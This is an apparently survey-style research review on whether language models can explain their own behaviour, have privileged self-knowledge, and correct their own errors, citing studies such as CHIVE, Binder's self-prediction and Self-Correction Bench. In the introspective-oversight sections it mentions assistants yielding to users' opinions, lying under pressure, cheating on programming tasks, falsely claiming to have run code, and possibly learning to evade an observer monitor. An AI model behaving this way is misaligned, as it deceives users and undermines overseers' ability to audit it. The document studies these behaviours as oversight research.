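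For each of two models, the team trained one copy on roughly 37,000 to 40,000 claims and another on roughly 22,000 to 34,000 reports. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so any gains it made couldn't have come from copying a stronger model.

### Predicting one edit and explaining freely

Neither model had trained on planted cues, so the usual cue tests were new to them. In one test, a user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma. In the other, an exam question contains a cue such as a professor's view. In half the cases, the cue had changed the answer. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the cue, before and after training.

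| Model and question | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made no difference | Exam cue changed the answer | Exam cue made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes or no | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, open "why?" | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, open "why?" | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

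Training on yes-or-no claims carried over to the cue tests in both models, whereas earlier training on planted cues had not carried over to a wholly new setting. The small model had answered yes to everything before training. It learned to tell cases where a cue had changed its answer from cases where it hadn't, very well for opinions but only partly for exam cues. The large model still rarely answered yes, and it missed 89% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did, so a lower threshold for "yes" would catch more of the cases it missed.

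Both models also improved on claims from investigations they hadn't trained on, including some based on transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool. On the transcript-based claims, they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no special training. A different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the skill need not involve inside knowledge.

Open explanations transferred much less well. The small model learned to name the cue, but it did so almost equally often whether or not the cue had mattered, which is no better than guessing. The large model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus's 0.64. Most of that gain came from the opinion test, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.65. On exam cues it rose from about 0.68 to 0.71, below Opus's score of about 0.78.

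The team also tested whether the explanations helped five simulators, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, judge the claims from new investigations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

A single simulator can therefore give a misleading measure of an explanation's quality. Poché and colleagues also found that results depend on the simulator, with Llama 3.1 8B reversing a pattern that three other models shared. A weak simulator is poor at predicting what the edit will do, so even a rough account of the causes helps. A strong simulator can already predict the effect of most edits from the transcript, and a specific but wrong explanation makes a good prediction worse. The people most likely to question a model closely, such as safety auditors, will probably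 use strong models to do it.

The format of the training reports may add to the problem. The reports cite rates that the investigator measured in experiments. The trained model runs no experiments before it answers, so when it writes that an edit would cut an error rate to 3%, it is guessing, even though the figure reads like a measurement. The team found that these specific claims were often wrong. However, training on a short paragraph instead of the full report worked about as well, so the format is unlikely to be the main cause.

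The tests may understate what the models learned. The cue tests use short prompts with one obvious cue, while the training conversations were long and had several plausible causes. A correct explanation may also fail to cover the edit the simulator has to judge. When the team looked only at cases with a single clear trigger and checked whether the explanation mentioned it, every trained model had improved. The team considers this result preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test.

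### Questions that name the suspected behaviour

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shows the broadest transfer so far. Qwen3.6-27B was given a separate role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer first learned to answer questions about what the assistant would do next and about traits that hidden instructions had given the assistant, such as talking like a pirate. It then practised reasoning about the assistant, partly on edits produced with CHIVE's method.

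The tests were unlike any of the training. They included detecting whether the assistant had given way to a user's moral opinion, lied under pressure, cheated on a programming task or claimed to have run code that it never ran. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript.

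Simple questions about a wide range of behaviour seem to have been enough to produce this result without CHIVE's practice in reasoning. That practice raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. But the observer did better when it answered immediately, and the first stage of training alone could bring its score for immediate answers to 0.904.

The researchers tested only one model, and the programming test had just 40 cases. They tested only yes-or-no questions and did not evaluate the observer's free-form answers, so someone has to suspect a behaviour before asking about it. Suspecting a behaviour is easier than knowing its cause, and an auditor could ask a standard list of such questions about every transcript, but would still miss any misbehaviour not on the list.

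### How far to trust an open answer

A trained model's explanation of why it acted as it did is best treated as a hypothesis that needs other evidence to support it. In the only study that trained models to give such explanations for varied, naturally occurring behaviour, one of two models beat chance on the cue tests, by 18 points, and the explanations misled the best readers.

Hypotheses are also fairly easy to get without a trained explainer. The CHIVE team took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool for reading a model's internal activations to find the cause of odd behaviour. The team described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A trained explainer is therefore most useful if it can tell which of several plausible causes is the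 real one. The yes-or-no results suggest that training improves this ability more dependably than free explanation.

Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model can check the model's explanation directly. A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigator, which is cheap for a serious incident but expensive for every odd response. Self-explanations would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Transfer tests that rely on prompt edits all leave out such cases, because without a working edit there is no answer to score the explanation against.

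## Do models know things about themselves that an outside observer could not learn?

A model may learn to describe its own behaviour accurately by studying examples of what it does, as an outsider could. It has privileged access only if it draws on something no outsider has, such as the computation that is about to produce its answer. Explanation training can succeed without privileged access, but a developer could then get equally good explanations by training a different model on the same examples.

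### How researchers test for it

In the standard test, researchers record how model A behaves, then train A and a second model, B, to predict that behaviour from the same examples. They then test both models on cases that neither has seen. If A relied only on the examples, B should predict A's behaviour equally well, and a more capable B should do better. If A still predicts its own behaviour more accurately, it has probably used information that the examples don't contain.

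A could also win because B is a poor learner. Researchers can check this by swapping the roles and seeing whether B wins when B is the subject. Similarity is harder to rule out. A model that closely resembled A might predict A well simply because it would behave in much the same way.

Li includes this test in a definition of introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model is self-consistent if its descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internal workings. The match is causal if changing one changes the other. For example, if training made a medical model less inclined to adopt a diagnosis that the user suggests, the model should stop reporting that such suggestions sway it. The privilege condition is hard to meet because Li also lets the second model run the first one and see its inputs and outputs. A model that only rehearses its answer and reports the result would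 not satisfy this condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense also requires representations about the model's own states, such as one that marks an answer as a guess. Using its activations is not enough, because a model does that in every task, including deciding whether a film review is positive. Accurate reports would not be enough either, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, and it would often be right.

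The stricter standard matters for claims about what happens inside a model. Li's standard is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model's explanations, because an accurate report that no outside observer could have given is valuable whatever mechanism produced it.

### Predicting one's own answers

The standard version of the test comes from Binder and colleagues, who asked models hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, a model is asked what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 such examples from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets.

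Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point, so the advantage may depend on how capable the model is.

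The models also learned how likely their different answers were, although each training example gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction would give a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On one task of this kind, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23 points to 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own behaviour. When GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama, its gap was 21.3 points. The effect was weaker for Llama on other tasks.

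Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers computing the answer it would give and later layers working out that answer's second character. This would explain some of the failures, such as the models' inability to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, because no single pass through the network computes that name. The models also did not improve consistently on tests of self-knowledge further from their training, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Nor could they tell when a stated opinion had biased their answers, a kind of influence that explanation training is meant to reveal.

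Explanations from models without such training also seem to contain some information specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation of an answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was a better guide to its behaviour, even when the other model was more capable. This held for every family they tested, including Gemma 3, whose models write no reasoning before they answer. But the other models had not been trained on the first model's behaviour, and with that training they might explain it equally well.

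Models can also describe preferences that they acquired in fine-tuning. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained models to make choices for invented characters, such as which of two hotels to book. Each character's choices followed a hidden formula,

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is a feature, such as room size or noise, and each p is a randomly generated weight. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. According to Singh and colleagues, the models nevertheless reported the weights accurately, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of monitoring a decision as they made it.

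Because the weights are random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense. But an outsider who saw the choices could estimate the weights by regression. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a later study with the same design, does this with 16 choices per character and checks the model's reports against the estimates. The result shows that a model can put into words something it learned only by practice, but it does not show that the model has information about itself beyond what its choices reveal.

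### Describing internal workings

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* extends the comparison from behaviour to the network's internals. Li's team trained models on three kinds of question and took the answers from experiments on the network.

One kind of question is about what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to some type of input, so a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The team feeds the direction into the explainer as if it were a word, and the explainer writes a description. The second kind is about activation patching. The explainer predicts how the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" would change if the researchers pasted in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The third kind is about how the answer to an exam question would change without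 a hint. Guo and colleagues later used the same task to study changing behaviour.

| Question | Model described | Score when it explains itself | Score of the other explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature represent? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| What would patching do to the output? | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| How would the answer change without the hint? | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

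(The feature scores are a judge's ratings out of 100. The others are the percentage of answers that were right in full.)

A model's advantage in describing its own features is largely shared by closely related models. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. Its activations have a different format, and when the team first trained a layer to translate between the two formats, its score rose to 74.1. An explainer has to learn to interpret another network's activations, which is easier if its own have nearly the same format.

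That is still a practical advantage, because labelled features are hard to obtain. By one measure, Llama reached 71% of its final score on unseen features with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

The hint task is better evidence of privileged access because the explainer reads only ordinary text. Qwen's 25-point lead therefore can't come from a familiar activation format, but it could still come from a broader similarity between the explainer and the model it explains. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic discusses this objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). One group of critics found that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than expected given that it is most like itself. Lindsey thinks models do have privileged access to their own learned abstractions,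 but that these results don't show any awareness of their own processing.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment on introspective coupling, a drifted model explained itself better than a freshly trained copy of its original did, even though the two models were closely related. This is evidence that similarity isn't the whole explanation.

### What an outside model can match

The critics Lindsey discusses also tested models' knowledge of language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' stated judgements about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

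A second dispute concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues replied that the model was judging the style of the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that the model's reports followed the style rather than the actual setting, and that a different model given the same prompt and text could infer the temperature just as well. A model can therefore describe itself correctly using only evidence available to an outside observer.

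These experiments asked models about themselves without training them to answer. Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training, so the negative results are weak evidence about what training could bring out. The null result in *Would this change your answer?* is harder to dismiss because its models were trained for the task. The researchers used claims from CHIVE, their system for finding the causes of odd behaviour, to train both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. They did the same for Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model judging itself.

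### Why two studies of Qwen and Llama disagree

Li's team found a large advantage with almost the same pair of models, except that the team's Llama had not been trained as an assistant. That may have put it at a disadvantage against Qwen, but several differences between the tasks probably matter more.

On the hint task, Qwen only has to predict a single letter, which it can compute in one pass as it reads the question. CHIVE's claims are about how often a behaviour appears across many long responses. If privileged access works by self-simulation, it should help a model predict the letter but not estimate how often the behaviour appears, just as Binder's models could predict a single character of text but not a story. CHIVE's questions are also about responses the model has already written, so an outsider can read those responses and look for signs of what influenced them.

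The form of the answer explains less. CHIVE asks for a yes or no, while the hint task also asks for the new letter. Qwen led by a wide margin on the hint task's yes-or-no part too, scoring 87.0 against Llama's 70.5, so inside knowledge seems to help with more than the letter. The fine-tuning method is not a convincing explanation either. CHIVE's Qwen3-8B experiments used LoRA at a rank too low for coupling in Guo and colleagues' tests, but Binder's Llama showed its advantage after LoRA training.

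Hints don't always produce an advantage, either. *Would this change your answer?* cites Binder and colleagues as having found none in a hint setting.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen and Llama respond alike to most of CHIVE's edits. If so, either model could usually predict the other's response by giving its own, and the test would be unlikely to detect inside knowledge. On Guo and colleagues' version of the hint task, the correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agreed on only 53% of questions, so that test had a much better chance of detecting it.

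Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found this kind of masking in a related problem, predicting from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations recorded as three models read questions. Some probes predicted a model's success from its own activations, and others from another model's activations on the same question. Across full sets of questions, using a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, the two models being compared were either both right or both wrong, so activations that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

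When the team looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's did. The advantage appeared for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, and it grew in deeper layers. This makes sense if each model has memorised different facts and its activations reflect whether it has recalled one. There was still no advantage on maths questions.

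Looking only at disagreements handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that the other model will succeed is now misleading. The 5% advantage therefore probably overstates how much inside information helps with factual questions. The maths result is more convincing, because the model's own activations offered no advantage even in a comparison that favoured them. Because a probe reads activations directly, the factual result shows that the information exists in the network, but not that the model can report it.

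Sorting CHIVE's claims the same way would help settle the dispute. If Qwen beat Llama only on edits that the two models respond to differently, the null result would be due to their shared behaviour. If Qwen had no advantage on those edits either, the kind of access that works for a single letter probably doesn't extend to longer behaviour.

### A large advantage in detecting misbehaviour

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a newer comparison, on much more varied behaviour, that favours privileged access. It compares the observer, which shares the assistant's weights, with two larger models trained on the same data. At detecting the assistant's misbehaviour, Inkling-Small averaged 0.684 and Nemotron 3 Super averaged 0.647, compared with 0.907 for the observer.

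Those two models were weak baselines, though. The best outside model, which only read the transcripts, scored 0.828 without special training, about 0.08 below the observer. A fairer test would give that model the same training.

The results still suggest that the observer uses something beyond the transcript. Its largest gains were on sycophancy and on "value leakage", in which unrelated information about values shifts a model's numerical estimates. Neither leaves much evidence in the transcript. Training the observer also made the assistant better at answering direct questions about its own conduct, raising its score from 0.776 to 0.892. The outside reader improved by only 0.02 on the retrained assistant's transcripts, so more revealing transcripts are unlikely to be the main reason.

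The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has become good at modelling the assistant. They trained it on questions about visible behaviour, and the shared weights could help with either.

### Detecting a planted thought

All these tests compare a model with an outsider. Lindsey instead puts something into the network that the text does not reveal and asks the model whether it notices. The method, called concept injection, is a form of activation steering. The added vector v is the difference between a model's activations on text about a concept and on neutral text, and h stands for the activations at one layer:

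h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Some of Anthropic's Claude models passed this test some of the time.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with coherent replies, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials, where there was none, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

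The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. At its best layer, Qwen named it correctly 13.9% of the time, and Llama 12.9%. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple." Even the correct guesses may not show recognition, because adding a concept's vector makes a model more likely to mention that concept anyway. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it.

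Some of the reported detections probably come from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about themselves. At one of the more favourable settings, injection also led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so some of the effect remains, but comparing it with an unaltered model exaggerates the effect.

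Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from other anomalies. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported injections in this condition too. When the researchers added an answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

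This shows that the reports do not specifically track changes to the activations, but not that an outsider could have made the same reports. In a real injection trial, the prompt contains no trace of the injected concept, so the model's reply depends on information that a reader of the prompt lacks. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design. But a model that notices only that something is odd has too little information to explain its answer, because an explanation has to identify what influenced the answer.

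### When the input gives the answer away

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that test whether a model can predict labels derived from its own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads short descriptions of actions, such as saying "I love you" to a crying baby. The researchers sort the descriptions into two groups according to the activations they produce, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label others. A model that succeeds seems to be reading its own activations.

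Singh and colleagues gave a basic classifier only the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The labels came from activations, but they followed properties of the text that anyone could use to predict them. In a related setup, the researchers scrambled the original labels so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

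They found the same in a study of conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. The labels described how strongly each claim was represented inside the model. For the claim from memory in Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the two names scored 57%, while the model scored 48% on its own states.

The same could easily happen with explanation training. If the right explanation can be predicted from the input alone, the model will earn its reward by learning that pattern, even when the trainers took their labels from inside the network. Training an outside model or a simple classifier on the same data would reveal this before anyone credited the model with self-knowledge.

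### Looking for a shared cause

Comparing models can show that one has an advantage but not where it comes from. In its study of preference weights, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for the source directly. It calls a report grounded if the report and the behaviour it describes have the same cause inside the network.

The researchers taught Qwen3-32B the preferences of 100 characters and saved the model at two stages. At the earlier stage, the model's choices correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82), but its stated weights correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). At the later stage, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state any weights. Smaller models learned to choose almost as well but not to report their weights accurately, and in those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights correlated somewhat negatively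 with the choices.

The difference seems to lie partly in where the network stores a preference. When the researchers removed the added weights layer by layer, the newer version's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the older version's. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, this time adjusting only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40, and its reports improved markedly. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the layers that turn information into words to use it.

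They also measured which of the added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, in 32 pairs of accurate and inaccurate reporters trained on the same characters. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. As a check, they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many of these weights as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

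So an accurate report can rely on some of the same internal mechanisms as the behaviour it describes. Guo and colleagues' patching experiments suggested the same for trained explanations. By contrast, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models without such training could change how they described their appetite for risk independently of their choices. But the similarity measure can't yet certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some models that reported accurately scored low, and the researchers suggest that they may have been right for the wrong reasons.

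A report can also be grounded without being privileged. The preference weights drive both the model's choices and its reports, but an outsider could still recover the weights from the choices. Grounding matters more than privilege for whether a report will stay accurate when the behaviour changes, because a change to the shared cause should alter both the behaviour and the report.

### What an inside view would be worth

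Much of the best evidence for privileged access concerns questions that nobody needs a model to answer about itself, because anyone with the prompt can run the model and see what it does. Li's definition, read strictly, might not count these cases as privileged access, since a second model could also run the first one.

Privileged access would be most valuable for behaviour that running the model is unlikely to reveal. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, when some unusual combination of details appears. The examples used to train an explainer will almost certainly include no such case. An outside model would have to generalise from ordinary behaviour, and so would a model that explains itself without privileged access.

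Privileged access might help here, but the kind that researchers have demonstrated may not. In Binder's experiments and on the hint task, the prompt contains the question at issue. A general question about when the model would give dangerous advice doesn't contain the unusual details that trigger that advice, so it may not set off the relevant computation. Blandfort and Pawar suspect the same difficulty with general tendencies. The preference experiments are more encouraging because they show that a model can learn to state a general tendency that nobody had described to it. But those preferences governed every choice the model made in training, whereas a rare trigger would seldom affect its behavior.

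Self-explanation has some advantages even if an outside observer can match its accuracy. A user can question the model in the same conversation, and the developer doesn't have to train and run a second system. Self-explanation may also need fewer training examples. Developers of the most capable model may have no stronger model to use as an observer, only one of similar ability.

For an audit, though, an outside explainer would usually be better if it were equally accurate. A self-explainer shares weights with the model being audited, so a fault in the model could also distort its explanation. The researchers who trained the observer consider this plausible, since the training changed the assistant's behaviour. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

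An auditor with the resources should therefore train both the self-explainer and an outside explainer, and compare their explanations. The self-explanation probably adds little when the two agree. If they disagree, the auditor can run the model to see which was right. If the self-explainer is usually right, its explanations deserve more weight in cases that can't be checked this way.

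## Can models find and fix their own errors without outside feedback?

A model doesn't fix its errors by explaining itself accurately. Pres and colleagues think models can learn to fix their errors, which requires them to judge their answers as well as describe them.

Correcting an answer takes three steps. If a model gets the wrong total for a restaurant bill, it has to notice that the total is wrong, find the line where it added incorrectly, and fix that line without making a new mistake. A model that can't add needs to learn arithmetic, but one that never checks its total may only need something that makes it check.

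Outside feedback can do some of these steps for the model. If a programmer runs the model's code and pastes in the error message, the message shows that something is wrong and often where. Even "are you sure?" is a hint if the user asks it only after wrong answers. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no such information, because it gets the same request to review its answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

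### What a second look gains and loses

A model that reviews all its answers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. On review, it flags half of the 30 wrong answers and corrects 60% of those, which gains 9 right answers. If it also flags 10% of the right answers and changes 80% of those to wrong ones, it loses 5.6, for a net gain of 3.4. If it flags 20% of the right answers instead, it loses 11.2, for a net loss of 2.2.

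In general, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · d · r − a · f · s,

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, d is the share of errors flagged, r is the share of flagged errors repaired, f is the share of right answers flagged, and s is the share of those spoiled. With the figures above, the model breaks even when f is about 16%.

The same review does more harm to a better model. If 95 of the 100 answers were right at first, the model would have only five errors to find, and the review would break even at an f of about 2%. So as a model's first answers improve, it needs much better judgement to benefit from reviewing them.

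### The early experiments

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without outside feedback and tested whether models could do it. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using that review. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on maths but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a set of common-sense questions. The wrong options in that set often sound relevant, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have pushed it towards them.

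Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. This sets f to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions this way. But each question has five options, and replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options would have reached about 88% in two tries, so nearly all of the gain came from using the answer key.

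They found fault with two other comparisons. Self-correction uses several responses per question, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computing time. Copies of a model that debated their answers to maths problems scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, an apparent gain came from a review prompt that spelled out requirements missing from the original request. Putting those requirements in the original request raised the first-attempt score to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

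*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that models could correct themselves if the prompt did not suggest that the answer was wrong and the temperature was zero, which removes randomness. These conditions are probably not sufficient. Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero with a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and its maths accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 88%. Neither result is very secure, because the fall amounts to seven questions out of 200 and the later paper gives no error bars.

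Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using feedback it was prompted to give itself. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a fine-tuning method that trains a model on its own first and second attempts. After training, the model's second attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems, were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. SCoRe worked mainly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers that the model fixed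 rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%.

The training has to use the model's own errors. Another method in the same study trained the model on ready-made pairs of a wrong answer and its correction. After this training, the model repaired a fixed collection of faulty programs nearly as well as it did after SCoRe, but it became worse at correcting programs it had just written.

SCoRe needed an answer key during training, though not afterwards. Pres and colleagues hope instead for improvement on questions for which nobody has a key.

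### When checking is easier than answering

Self-correction without an answer key, like consistency training, depends on the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If checking were just as hard, a model that could recognise the right answer would usually have given it in the first place.

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. In Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", a model might propose that A is true and B and C are false. The first clause holds but the second fails, which shows that the answer is wrong and where the error is. Setting C to true fixes it. With many variables and clauses, finding a solution can require an enormous search, but checking one still only requires reading through the clauses.

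Factual questions are different because a model without outside sources can only check its answer against the memory that produced it. If that memory has the wrong designer for a bridge, for example, rereading the answer won't reveal the error.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared these situations in five more recent models, with no outside feedback and the temperature set to zero. Their tests included SAT questions and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which demands expert knowledge. They report how many of all the answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The following rates are those figures divided by the number of answers that were initially wrong and initially right, respectively.

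| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is version 3 on SAT and version 2.5 on HLE.)

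The SAT results largely fit the premise. The models fixed at least half of their errors and rarely changed a correct answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, and Gemini's from 97% to 100%.

Accuracy on HLE also rose for all five models, by between 1 and 7 points, but these gains are poor evidence that the models noticed their errors. Four of the models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. They gained overall only because they had so few right answers to begin with, between 9.5% and 16.5% of the total. If every question had five options, a model that was right 11% of the time, as Claude Haiku was, would raise its accuracy to 20% by replacing every answer with a random guess.

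A third set of tests, the reasoning benchmark BBEH, contains many kinds of tasks. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each task's answers are to check. The average gain from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and on tasks that required more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. On tasks rated low on both counts, such as recommending films, the models gained little or got worse.

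The premise also fails on tasks where nothing marks an answer as finished. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved slightly. But a model that nearly always changes its answer is not judging whether the answer needs changing, and the rate of change is easy to monitor without knowing the right answers.

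Stav and colleagues compared each second attempt only with the first and left comparisons with majority voting to later work, so Huang and colleagues' objection about computing time still applies. It matters less for SAT, where second attempts almost never spoiled a correct answer, which suggests real checking. On other tasks, a majority vote over a few independent attempts might have done as well.

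A model's judgment of its own answers can therefore be a useful signal for consistency training on code, puzzles and other work with explicit requirements, but on questions of fact or taste it may be little better than another guess.

### Errors that models fix only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error even when it knows the right answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes this failure from missing knowledge by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's reply begins by stating that the answer is 3, and the model continues from there. One model corrected the user at some length but ended its own reply without correcting the "3".

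The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

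Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People rarely publish their false starts, and the typical example in the usual collections of example answers contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. Examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens of such words. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced it by 89%.

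These effects are large, but every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The net effect on accuracy depends on that too. If a developer added the word only after wrong answers, the word itself would be outside feedback.

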